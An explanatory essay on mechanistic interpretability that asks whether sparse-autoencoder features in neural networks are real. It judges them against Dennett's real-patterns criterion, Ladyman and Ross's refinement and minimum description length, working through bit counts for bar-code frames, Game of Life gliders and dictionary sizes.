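# Real patterns and compression as a test of whether neural network features exist

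## Features, sparse dictionaries and description length

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by breaking the network into parts that people can understand one at a time. Most of them work with features. A feature is a direction in the space of the network's internal activity that they take to stand for a single thing, such as Arabic script or a legal citation. They find features by fitting a second model to recordings of that activity. Researchers disagree about whether the features were in the network beforehand or are a product of the fitting.

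The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a criterion for real patterns that might help settle whether neural network features exist. A pattern is real, on his account, if it allows a description of the data shorter than a list of every data point. James Ladyman and Don Ross later tightened this condition. Information theory offers ways to measure the length of such descriptions in bits. To test features this way, researchers need to know fairly exactly what a feature is, how to obtain one and how many bits it takes to describe one.

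### Activations and neurons

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a grid of weights learned in training, and usually passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. The numbers that a layer computes for one input are its activations. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a new list of activations at each token. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) studied a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model. Each token therefore gave them 512 numbers, or one point in a 512-dimensional space, and they collected 8 billion such points. A set of features is a proposed way to describe data like these.

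Each position in the list belongs to one neuron, and researchers can try to interpret each neuron separately by looking at which inputs make its number large. This works for some neurons, such as those in image classifiers that respond to curves and little else. Very often it fails because the neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. One neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and a well-known neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

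### Superposition

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. An n-dimensional space can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent many more than n features if it tolerates some interference, meaning that one active feature looks like slight activity in the features whose directions overlap with its own. This interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is present on few inputs, because overlapping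 features are then seldom present together.

The smallest possible case fits two features into one neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), and the neuron's value is the first minus the second. A value of 1 means only the first feature is present, and −1 means only the second is. A value of 0 means that neither is present or that both are, in which case both are lost. If each feature is independently present on 1% of inputs, both are present on one input in 10,000. A rule that handles positive and negative values separately then recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature, while a purely linear rule recovers at most half, however rare the features are.

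Superposition would make polysemantic neurons inevitable, but finding polysemantic neurons does not prove superposition. If two features each have their own neuron, rotating the pair of directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, no information is lost, and there are still only two features in two dimensions. Bricken and colleagues describe another way neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. In their example, a network with a single on-off neuron has to predict the next token for four features that never occur together. Its prediction error is lower if the neuron fires for two of the features (about 0.7) than if it fires for just one (about 0.8), so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

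The word "feature" is used rather loosely. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property of the input that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They preferred the last but admitted that it is slightly circular. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers also use the word both for something inside the network and for the thing in the world that it represents, so "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" can mean a direction in activation space or the bridge itself. Questions about compression concern the internal sense, in which a feature is a direction in activation space together with a strength on each input. This definition rightly leaves open whether such a direction is real.

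### The sparse autoencoder

If the superposition hypothesis is right, researchers cannot read features directly from individual neurons and have to estimate them. They usually look for a dictionary, a set of directions from which each recorded activation can be rebuilt as a weighted sum of a few. The standard tool for learning a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one hidden layer that is wider than its input. Most later designs modify the version in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), which processes an activation x as follows.

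1. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative values with zero: z = ReLU(Mx + b). Each entry of z is the strength of one feature on this input.
2. In a trained SAE most entries of z are exactly zero. The few that are not are the active features.
3. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features, weighted by their strengths: x̂ = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … This step is linear, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x.
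4. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + …). The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term charges for every unit of feature strength, and α sets how heavily.

The directions have a fixed length of one, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty on strengths by making its directions longer and its strengths smaller. Training uses no labels, and the loss has no term for what a feature means or what later layers do with it.

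The encoder is deliberately crude, consisting of one matrix and a cut-off at zero. Finding the sparsest combination of directions that reproduces an activation is a very hard computational problem, and much stronger methods exist. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE partly because it scales to billions of data points, and partly because they worried that stronger methods might find features that the network itself cannot access. That worry already involves a judgement about which features count as the network's own.

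Researchers report the sparsity of a trained dictionary as its L0, the average number of features active on one input. A lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. The loss above controls L0 only indirectly, because it penalizes the total strength of the features rather than their number. This penalty also biases the strengths downwards. Later designs control the number more directly. TopK, for example, keeps the k strongest features on each input and sets the rest to zero.

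The researcher also chooses the dictionary's size, which is the number of directions it contains. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features on the same layer of 512 neurons. Shi and colleagues stress that size is a setting of the method, not a count of the network's features. Size, sparsity and reconstruction error make up a dictionary's operating point, and the training procedure doesn't determine which operating point is correct.

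The features change with the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 512 features has one for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits. Their dictionary of 4,096 has three, one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text, and their dictionary of 16,384 has many more. This is called feature splitting, in which several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one feature in a smaller one. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. Shi and colleagues are more cautious, because a finer dictionary can also score better on the loss without recovering anything more from the network.

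### Codes and entropy

A code assigns a string of 0s and 1s to every possible message, so that the receiver can always recover the message and tell where each string ends. The description length of some data is the number of bits it takes to send them under a given code. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald gives the basic intuition that "any regularity in the data can be used to *compress* the data". He compares three strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second records tosses of a fair coin, and any code agreed on beforehand has less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than 20 bits on it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, in no particular order, and can be compressed to about 7,200 bits.

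The figure of 7,200 comes from a correspondence between codes and probabilities. For any assignment of probabilities to messages, there is a code that uses −log₂ P bits for a message of probability P, so more probable messages get shorter strings. If the probabilities match the true frequencies, no other code has a shorter average length, and that average is the entropy of the source.

A feature that is active on 1% of inputs is a more lopsided source of this kind. Signalling "on" takes −log₂ 0.01, or 6.6 bits, and signalling "off" takes −log₂ 0.99, or 0.014 bits. The average is 0.01 × 6.6 + 0.99 × 0.014, or about 0.08 bits per input. (Fractions of a bit are possible because one code can cover a long run of inputs.) A feature that is active half the time needs a full bit per input. So the on-off pattern of 4,096 independent features, each active on 1% of inputs, takes about 330 bits per input,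 compared with 4,096 bits if each feature's state is listed separately. Encoding the strengths of the active features takes additional bits.

Sparse features therefore take few bits to describe, which is why sparsity and compression so often appear together in this literature. But they are not the same. Shi and colleagues note that specifying which k of d features are active takes on the order of k log₂(d/k) bits. This formula gives about 270 bits for 40 active features out of 4,096, and about 360 bits for 30 out of 131,072. The second dictionary has the lower L0, but specifying its active features takes more bits because there are more features to choose from.

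### Paying for the model

A short encoding proves nothing if the sender may design the code after seeing the data. Grünwald points out that one can always choose a code in which the data set at hand is the single digit 1. The cure is to charge for the codebook too. In a two-part code the sender first transmits a hypothesis H and then the data D encoded with its help, and the total is

L(H) + L(D|H).

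Minimum description length (MDL) is the principle of choosing the hypothesis that minimizes this total. Grünwald's standard example is fitting a curve to points. A straight line takes few bits to state but leaves large deviations to encode. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are points passes through every point and leaves no deviations, but stating its coefficients uses up the bits saved. A fairly simple curve that fits fairly well gives the shortest total, and such a curve also tends to predict new points better.

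For a dictionary, H consists of the feature directions and the rules for encoding strengths, while D given H consists of each input's active features, their strengths and the reconstruction error. H can add very little to the total description length when the data set is large. A dictionary of 16,384 directions in 512 dimensions contains about 8.4 million numbers, or about a thousandth of a number per activation when spread over 8 billion activations. On data sets that large, dictionary size is limited mainly by the number of bits needed to identify the active features. On a small data set, the dictionary itself can take more bits than everything else combined.

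The same hypothesis can have a large L(H) under one code and a small L(H) under another. Grünwald concedes that without a further principle for choosing the code, the procedure risks becoming arbitrary. Later versions of MDL replace the two parts with a single code for a whole family of hypotheses, which removes the arbitrariness for many well-behaved statistical models, though not all.

Measuring description length also requires deciding how to handle the SAE's reconstruction errors. MDL in Grünwald's presentation uses only lossless codes, from which the receiver recovers the data exactly, but an SAE's reconstruction is never exact. One option is to also send the difference x − x̂, to a fixed number of decimal places, so that the whole description is lossless to that precision. The alternative is a lossy description, which leaves out the difference and allows any reconstruction whose error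 is within a chosen tolerance. A lossy description can be made as short as one likes by setting the tolerance large enough, so a bit count means very little unless the tolerance is reported with it.

The ideal code for a data set is the shortest computer program that prints it and then halts, and the length of that program is the data set's Kolmogorov complexity. Switching between any two general-purpose programming languages changes this length by at most a constant that does not grow with the data, so the choice of language is negligible for long enough data. But no program can find the shortest program for every data set, and on small data sets the constant may be larger than any difference of interest. Practical MDL therefore uses restricted codes whose lengths people can compute, although these codes miss some regularities. A sparse dictionary is one such code. If a network lays out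 the days of the week in a circle, a dictionary of straight directions may describe the circle inefficiently, and its failure to compress would not mean that there was no pattern.

### Part of the network or product of the method

Bricken and colleagues ask whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They say they are agnostic but lean somewhat towards the first view, because similar features appear in separately trained models.

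A realist says that the network represents its inputs with a definite set of features, which exist before anyone trains a dictionary. On this view, a dictionary can capture those features correctly or incorrectly, and feature splitting is a sign that the dictionary is wrong or unfinished. Cunningham and colleagues build the realist assumption into their set-up by supposing that each activation is a sparse sum of unknown "ground truth network features" for the SAE to find.

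An instrumentalist treats a dictionary as a device for summarising activations, and requires only that its features be useful. On this view, two dictionaries that serve equally well for prediction and control are equally good, and no further fact about the network makes one of them more correct. Williams and colleagues come close to this position. They question whether a network has one true decomposition, and observe that feature splitting looks like a defect only to someone who assumes there is one.

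Neither side can settle the matter by inspection, since nobody has a list of a language model's features to check a dictionary against. If people judge whether the features make sense, the result depends partly on those people. Description length looks attractive by comparison. Anyone can compute it from the activations once the code and the tolerance are fixed. It puts dictionaries of different sizes on one scale, along with the option of using no features, and the result can count against the features. It also doesn't require a known truth to compare with. Jorma Rissanen, the main originator of MDL, held that regularities are present in data whether or not any model of the data is true.

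A realist may find that last point a little too permissive. Activations depend on the input text as well as the network, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE's features could in theory capture structure in the text that has no bearing on how the network works. Such features might compress the activations very well.

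## Dennett on patterns that shorten a description

Philosophers were having much the same dispute about beliefs long before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder. People predict one another remarkably well by talking about beliefs and desires, a practice philosophers call folk psychology. Yet it isn't obvious that anything in the brain corresponds to a single belief. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) complained that philosophers generally allowed only two answers, that beliefs exist or that they don't, and argued for a position in between.

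Dennett had earlier compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, and no special piece of matter there does the pulling. One critic objected that centres of gravity are only useful fictions, and another objected that they are perfectly real. Dennett set aside whether abstract objects exist in general and asked which of them are worth taking seriously. His example of one that isn't is the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. This point is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but no science has any use for it. He used a simpler case, dots on a page, to explain what a good abstraction has that this one lacks.

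### The bar code in bits

Dennett used a single program to print six frames of 900 dots each. The program prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white along each row, which produces five black squares, a pattern he calls bar code. It also gets some dots wrong at random, and the frames, labelled A to F, differ mainly in how many dots are wrong. Frame D has 1% noise and looks almost perfect, while frame F has 50% and looks like static.

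To decide whether bar code is really there in a frame, Dennett asks how many bits it would take to send the frame to someone else. The bit map, his term for a list of every dot, takes 900 bits whatever the frame looks like. The sender could instead describe the pattern and list the exceptions, for example by saying that the frame has ten rows of ninety dots, ten black then ten white and so on, except for dots 57, 88 and any others that don't fit. Dennett counts the pattern as real if some such description is shorter than the bit map.

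Dennett doesn't do the arithmetic, but it is instructive. The obvious way to list the exceptions is to number the dots, which takes 10 bits per exception. A better way is to mark every dot as right or wrong and compress the marks, in the same way as the on-off record of a rarely active feature. If a fraction p of the dots are wrong, this takes about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

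| Noise | Frames | Wrong dots | Numbered list (bits) | Compressed marks (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | D | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | B | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | A, C | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| 33% | E | 297 | 2,970 | 823 |
| 50% | F | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

If the errors are listed by position, describing the frame as a bar code with errors saves nothing even at 10% noise. If each dot is instead marked as right or wrong and the marks are compressed, the description still saves 77 bits at 33% noise. The saving disappears only at 50%, where no pattern is left.

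Both columns leave out the bits needed to state bar code itself. In a code designed for grids this might take 30 bits, and the description would still be shorter than the bit map for every frame except F. In English, at 8 bits a character, it takes over 400 bits, and frames A, C and E then take fewer bits to send as bit maps. Dennett counts bar code as a pattern in frames A to E. His criterion allows this because it requires only that a shorter description exists in some code.

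A sender could cheat by naming the frames with letters and transmitting frame F as "F", which is far shorter than 900 bits. Dennett rules this out by requiring a description to belong to a general system. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, and a system of names for all of them needs names up to 900 bits long. MDL prevents the same cheating by counting the codebook's length as part of the total message length.

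The philosopher Tyler Millhouse made a similar point with six images of a checkerboard, each noisier than the last and 65 KB before compression. Their compressed sizes, which Geometry Matters reproduces, are 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB, so a pattern can evidently be more or less present.

### Patterns that nobody sees

Frame F came from the same program as the others, but Dennett denies that bar code is still there, hidden by the noise. He thinks that a pattern is by definition something an observer could recognise, and that how a frame was produced doesn't settle which patterns it contains.

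He illustrates the converse with a second set of frames. In these he scattered black dots around five evenly spaced centres, so that the black faded gradually into white. He then picked three vertically adjacent dots at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. After many repetitions of this step, bars with fairly sharp edges emerged, although nothing in the procedure specified where an edge should go. Dennett thinks it can be rational to describe the result as bar code even if you know that a different process produced it.

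A pattern is real if some description of it is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it", so the observer need only be a possible one. Suppose you rewrite frame B in hexadecimal, so that each character stands for four dots. The result looks random to a human reader because groups of four don't line up with blocks of ten, but the pattern is still there, and creatures with different senses or interests might notice it immediately. Expertise also affects which patterns people notice. Strong chess players can reproduce a position from a real game after a glance but do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random, whereas a novice finds both boards equally hard.

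Taken literally, the criterion counts more patterns as real than Dennett does. His noise was only pseudo-random, and he remarks in a footnote that a computer's random number generator is a short program. Someone who had that program could send frame F as "bar code, but change the dots that this generator picks", which might well take fewer than 900 bits. Bar code would then be a real pattern in frame F, which Dennett presents as having no pattern.

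### Jones and Brown

How much of the noise a description should include depends on what the description is for. Sometimes people need an exact copy, including every wrong dot. Sometimes they care only about the amount of noise, and then "bar code with 25% noise" describes frames A and C equally well. Often they ignore the noise. Dennett thinks all of these choices are legitimate, and that two people can therefore see different patterns in the same data without either being mistaken.

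In Dennett's example, two observers, Jones and Brown, bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses the bar code pattern as it appears in frame E and allows for its high error rate. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise. His pattern is much more complicated, but he is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown claims his pattern is the real one. Jones answers that he is getting just as rich, because his predictions take less work, so he can place more bets.

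Counting bits would usually break this tie. Correcting the errors in 900 dots takes about 258 bits at Brown's 5% error rate and 823 at Jones's 33%. Brown therefore has the shorter description unless his pattern takes at least 565 bits more to state than Jones's bar code does. Jones's pattern can still be worth using because it takes less calculation, which description length does not measure. The two descriptions also do not really conflict here, since Brown has added a second pattern on top of Jones's.

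In Dennett's other example, Brown and Jones have conflicting interpretations of a woman called Ella. Each attributes a set of beliefs and desires to her and uses it to predict what she will do. The interpretations agree on most things but idealise her in different ways, so their predictions sometimes differ. In the most dramatic case, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If Brown turns out to be right, Jones can put this down to noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted what Ella would order for dinner. If each of them wins some of these disagreements, with no pattern that either could use to improve his predictions, Dennett sees no ground for calling one interpretation closer to the truth. In his view there would be "two different, but equally real, patterns discernible in the noisy world", and no further fact would decide between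 them.

This goes further than the harmless relativism of choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The philosopher Donald Davidson used that comparison for rival interpretations of a speaker. Dennett rejects it because the choice of scale never leads to disagreement about the weather, whereas Brown and Jones can disagree about whether Ella will live. He still considers an interpretation wrong if it needs ever more far-fetched excuses for its failures.

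Dennett accepts that the tie will often break eventually, because one interpretation will extend better to new cases, but he claims that it need not always break. I think it matters that he stipulates the tie over Ella instead of finding one in real data. Some mathematics also weighs against him. Cosma Shalizi, in his Bactra Review piece on *Brainchildren*, notes that he and James Crutchfield have a uniqueness proof in computational mechanics, a theory of pattern and prediction, but he declines to say what it implies for Dennett. Jones, at any rate, is satisfied with predictions that take little effort and isn't looking for the best possible ones.

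### Gliders

Dennett uses John Conway's Game of Life as an intermediate step between dots on a page and beliefs. Life takes place on a grid of cells, each on or off, and time advances in ticks. If exactly three of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell will be on at the next tick. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. Otherwise it will be off. This rule is the complete physics of the Life world, so anyone who applies it can predict the future without error.

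Some configurations behave in ways that are easier to describe without mentioning cells. A glider is a group of five "on" cells that changes shape and, after four ticks, returns to its original shape one cell further along a diagonal. An eater is a configuration that can destroy a glider and then repair itself. Strictly speaking, nothing moves in Life because cells only switch on and off, but people who describe large configurations in terms of gliders can predict what they will do if no stray debris gets in the way.

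Gliders shorten the description of a single moment. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, the positions of five separate cells take about 100 bits. A glider takes 24 bits, 20 for its position and 4 for which of its 16 forms it has. Gliders help less in describing a sequence of moments, because the starting grid and Conway's rule already determine everything that follows. There, they mainly save computation. Predicting an undisturbed glider 400 ticks ahead takes one step of arithmetic (it will be 100 cells further along), while applying the rule to the whole grid takes over 400 million cell updates.

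Dennett conflates two kinds of saving, a shorter description and less calculation. He notes that a large enough Life configuration can work as a general-purpose computer, and imagines one that plays chess. An observer who realises this can predict the next configuration by asking what a good player would do, without tracking trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Dennett calls this difference compression, but he is comparing amounts of calculation. A pattern could shorten a description a lot and save little calculation, or the reverse.

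### Mild realism about beliefs

Using beliefs to predict that someone will duck a thrown brick saves work on the same scale, since the alternative is to trace photons and neurotransmitters. Dennett concludes that beliefs are real in the way that useful patterns are, and he calls this view mild realism.

Dennett's main realist opponent is Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are real only if they match structures in the brain, written in a "language of thought". For Fodor, behaviour resembles the first set of frames, in which a clean process produces the pattern and noise then obscures it. Dennett thinks it could equally well resemble the second set, in which many small causes together produce an orderly pattern. Beliefs would then be real even if a neuroscientist could never locate one in the brain. Davidson is a more moderate realist than Fodor, and differs from Dennett mainly over whether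 rival interpretations can conflict as deeply as those of Ella.

Paul Churchland, an eliminativist, expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better than folk psychology that people will give up the concept of belief. Dennett agrees that a finer description would predict more, but argues that one hardly shorter than a neuron-by-neuron bit map would be too cumbersome for anyone to adopt. Richard Rorty held that the pattern exists only in the observer's interpretation. Dennett answers that astrology also offers an elaborate system of patterns, but nobody has got rich by betting on them.

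Mild realism allows beliefs to have effects. Dennett argues that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has also found a causal power, which experimenters can test by changing one thing at a time. A sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what it means to passers-by predicts its success better than its typeface does.

Dennett declines to say whether his view is realist or instrumentalist, which has frustrated readers. Millhouse (2021) argues that its degree of realism remains unclear, and proposes asking instead how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short program can interpret it that way. Ladyman and Ross instead added explicit conditions about prediction and indispensability.

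### Dictionaries as patterns

Dennett's test applies fairly directly to neural networks. The table of recorded activations is the bit map, a dictionary of features is the pattern, and the reconstruction error is the noise. On this view, features are real if the dictionary, the active features and the corrections together take fewer bits than the table. It wouldn't matter whether training had produced the features in a tidy way, or whether anyone had found the dictionary yet. Researchers who preferred a small dictionary with large errors and those who preferred a large one with small errors could be in the position of Jones and Brown.

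The noise is of a rather different kind, though. In frame D, 99% of the dots are exactly right and the sender corrects the rest. An SAE gets nearly every number slightly wrong, so an exact description has to correct all of them, and the dictionary helps only by making the corrections smaller. As a rule of thumb, halving the typical error saves one bit per number, or 512 bits for an activation of 512 numbers. (How much error a description may leave uncorrected is a separate question.)

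Dennett's bar code pattern also takes only a line to state, whereas a dictionary of 16,384 directions takes as many bits as a bit map of 16,384 activation vectors at the same precision. For any smaller sample, a description that includes the dictionary must therefore be longer than the bit map.

The comparison with Life is looser still. Conway's rule is known and simple. A network's weights are also known, and together with the input text they reproduce every number in the activation table. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes at most 16 bits to send, while 512 activations at 16 bits each take 8,192, so for a large enough table the text and weights are far shorter than the bit map, even though they contain no list of features. Because a description can so easily be shorter than the bit map without using features, the case for features has to rest partly on their making prediction easier,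 as gliders do. But anyone can verify from Conway's rule that an undisturbed glider keeps going, and researchers have no comparable way to derive a dictionary's features from the weights, which are far from simple.

### An exchange about language models

The most direct recent application of Dennett's idea to neural networks concerns grammar. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2026), Futrell and Mahowald argue that linguistic structure is a real pattern. Their main example is subject-verb agreement. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet". In their data, GPT-2, an early language model, always gives the correct verb a higher probability when the subject is plural, and does so in 79% of cases when it is singular. Humans are 85% accurate on the task.

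Futrell and Mahowald expect the machinery behind this behaviour to be messy and to correspond only roughly to a category such as "grammatical subject", but they don't think this makes the category any less real. They borrow Dennett's example of aliens who predict human movements from atomic physics without knowing that anyone wants coffee. The aliens' theory might be perfectly accurate, but it would be very cumbersome and would miss a generalisation. Futrell and Mahowald also connect real patterns to how language models learn. A model that predicts the next token has to find a compressed representation of the preceding text, and if grammar is real, it will be part of what makes that compression possible. As they write, "Compressibility is structure". Their argument is qualitative. It relies on how hopeless a description without grammar would be, and doesn't compare the lengths of descriptions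 with and without grammar in bits.

The journal published the article with a set of commentaries. In *The language of real patterns*, Nefdt and Ladyman relate the idea to its use in philosophy of science and to the modal structure of models, roughly what the models imply about what could or must happen. They also question whether language technology and formal linguistics converge on the same patterns. In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) take Nefdt and Ladyman to be asking whether the patterns are in the language or in the head, and whether the account is the wrong way round, since in Life simple rules produce complicated patterns, while in language a complicated mechanism underlies a fairly simple theory.

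Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are a better comparison than the Game of Life. People believe that the moon isn't made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, so there is probably nothing in the head that consistently corresponds to a belief. The concept of belief still helps predict what people do. This seems like a good answer for grammar, and it is close to Dennett's own answer to Fodor.

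Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that talk of real patterns understates what interpretability research can find. In his commentary, *Keeping it real*, he argues that language models implement specific algorithms for linguistic tasks. Researchers can test for these with causal abstraction, in which they change a network's internal states and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. Futrell and Mahowald welcome such tests but expect less tidy results. They warn that researchers using an overly flexible interpretability method can find structure that isn't in the network.

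Millière's challenge is harder to avoid for features than for grammar. Grammar can be a real pattern in a model's output regardless of how the model works internally, but a feature is supposed to be part of how the network represents its input.

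## Ladyman and Ross on prediction and indispensability

Dennett's criterion determines whether a data set contains a pattern, but not which patterns it contains. If one dictionary describes the activations in fewer bits than the bit map, many others will too. Even with a useless direction added to a good dictionary, or a copy of one feature tilted by a degree or two, the description would usually still be shorter than the bit map. A test for whether a particular feature exists must be able to reject features that contribute nothing.

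The philosopher Don Ross proposed a general theory of existence based on Dennett's approach in *Rainforest Realism* (2000). In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), Ladyman and Ross made it the part of their metaphysics that deals with the special sciences (roughly, every science except fundamental physics). Ladyman acknowledges in a later chapter, *Patterns All The Way Up*, that Dennett had not envisaged this use of his work and was sceptical of metaphysics.

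### The rainforest

Ladyman and Ross's "rainforest" view is a reply to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who preferred a sparse "desert" of entities. Quine held that people should believe in whatever their best overall scientific theory has to refer to. He expected that theory to refer only to physical objects and sets, which would exclude viruses and markets. Ladyman objects that the best fundamental physics is still incomplete, so for now nothing qualifies as existing by Quine's standard.

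A rainforest realist holds that many kinds of thing exist at many scales. Gases exist as well as molecules, although a few molecules in a vast empty volume do not make a gas. Ladyman and Ross don't assume that there is a bottom level on which the reality of everything else depends.

But rainforest realism doesn't count every object as real. Philosophers often test theories of existence on gerrymandered objects, which are assembled arbitrarily. Examples include the "trout-turkey", made up of one trout and one turkey, and Dennett's lost socks. One can always write a mathematical function that describes such an object's past, but Ross pointed out that the function won't extend into the future.

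Ladyman and Ross use "real" in a fairly modest sense. They call themselves instrumentalists about self-subsistent individual objects, including chairs and electrons, and realists about what science describes. A feature that met their standard would be as real as an electron, which is as much as most researchers could want. It wouldn't have to be a separate object inside the network.

### The definition

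Suñé and Martínez (2019), in *Real patterns and indispensability*, reproduce Ladyman and Ross's definition and examine its wording closely. In paraphrase, a pattern P is real if it meets these conditions:

1. P is projectible.
2. A model of P carries information about some pattern D, in an encoding with less logical depth than the bit map of D.
3. No physically possible device could project D by using some other real pattern that has less logical depth than P.

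To project y from x is to calculate y from x. An astronomer who knows the current positions and velocities of several bodies can use the equations of gravity to project where one of them will be next year. A pattern P is projectible if it supports calculations like this for many values of x that nobody has observed. Ladyman and Ross included unobserved cases in the definition to rule out a computer whose only rule is "given this x, output this y".

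Suñé and Martínez doubt that the addition is enough. Someone could cheat by packing all the inputs into one long list and all the outputs into another, then using a single rule to get from one list to the other. To prevent this, they require the machine that does the projecting to be very short. This seems right, because a lookup table, unlike an equation of motion, gets longer with every case it covers.

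The condition about encodings is Dennett's, except that it uses logical depth instead of length. It refers to models because scientists often have no direct access to the pattern, as with the interior of the Sun.

The last condition is new and is meant to make real patterns indispensable. As Suñé and Martínez state the underlying principle, we should accept all the patterns needed for a lossless reconstruction of the data, and no others. Ladyman and Ross present the principle as a form of Occam's razor.

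### Steps and bits

The logical depth of a string is the number of steps its shortest program takes to print it. Code length, the number of bits in that program, can be large when depth is small, and vice versa. The shortest program for a million coin tosses is about a million bits long, but it only copies out the tosses, so the string is shallow. A much shorter program can produce a messy Game of Life grid that has run for a million ticks from a small starting configuration, using the starting cells and Conway's rule. If there is no shortcut, the program has to update the whole grid a million times, so the final grid is deep.

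Dennett did not distinguish shorter descriptions from easier calculations. Ladyman and Ross's choice of depth emphasizes easier calculations. Suñé and Martínez find this choice idiosyncratic because most of the philosophical literature on real patterns uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program.

The choice matters for neural networks because the input text and the network's weights together form a short description that takes a lot of computation to use. In a network with a billion weights, computing the activations for one token takes up to about a billion multiplications. Adding up 40 feature directions of 4,096 numbers each takes about 160,000. If we count steps, a dictionary looks much better than the weights.

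Depth in the strict sense is a property of a string and its shortest program, not of whichever description a researcher finds convenient. The shortest program for a list of feature strengths probably runs the network, as the one for the activations does, and then runs the encoder. That would make the list at least as deep as the activations, so Ladyman and Ross's definition, applied strictly, might reject every feature. Suñé and Martínez replace depth with Kolmogorov complexity, which avoids this difficulty.

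### A pattern with noise attached

MDL already separates regularity from noise, but Suñé and Martínez argue that single patterns need a separate test. They say that MDL and its relatives return everything regular in a data set at once, while scientists usually study patterns that cover only part of it. Geneticists, for example, study CpG islands, stretches of DNA in which the base C is followed by G unusually often. Knowing where these islands are tells a geneticist something important about a genome but is far from enough to reconstruct it. Features are partial in the same way, since a dictionary may contain 16,384 of them and someone may reasonably ask about just one.

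Suñé and Martínez test single patterns using conditional Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of D, K(D), is the length of the shortest program that prints D, and K(D|P) is the length of the shortest program that does so when it can also read P. If D is a recording of a conversation and P is a library of statistics about speech, K(D|P) is usually smaller than K(D). The difference, K(D) − K(D|P), is the information that P carries about D.

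In these terms, they simplify Ladyman and Ross's definition to two conditions. P must carry some information about a data set D, and no Q simpler than P can determine D completely, meaning that K(D|Q) = 0.

Their counterexample starts with three random strings, A1, A2 and A3, of 200 megabytes (MB) each. Joined, they form A, which is 600 MB, and D consists of two copies of A. A is plainly a real pattern in D, because a program that can read A only has to print it twice. A1 is also a real pattern, because a program that can read it needs only about 400 MB more to specify D, instead of about 600 MB.

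Now let Q be A1 followed by 200 MB of fresh random digits unrelated to D. Half of Q is noise, and Q carries exactly as much information about D as A1 does. Q still counts as a real pattern, because only a simpler pattern that yields the *whole* of D could disqualify it, and no string under 600 MB can do that. Adding noise to a real pattern therefore produces another real pattern, provided the total length stays below K(D).

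Because of this fault, the condition against redundancy would never exclude an individual feature, even if most of its numbers were useless. A single direction in a layer of 512 neurons takes about 8,000 bits to state, and no description that short could reproduce a table of billions of activations.

Suñé and Martínez's replacement compares patterns by the particular information they carry. A pattern Q is dispensable for D if there is another pattern P such that

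K(D|P, Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q).

The equation holds when Q adds no information for someone who already has P. The inequality ensures that, of two patterns with the same information, the more complex one is the dispensable one. A pattern is real if it carries information about at least one data set for which it is not dispensable. A1 plus noise now fails this test, because A1 alone carries the same information and is half the length.

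This is a clear improvement, though it doesn't fully satisfy the principle behind it. A is enough to rebuild D, so a minimal list of patterns would contain only A. Yet A1 still counts as real, because no shorter string contains all its information. So do A2, A3 and any long piece of them. Suñé and Martínez welcome this, arguing that researchers who had discovered only A1 would have learned something valuable about D. Likewise, a broad feature and the narrower features it splits into could all be real.

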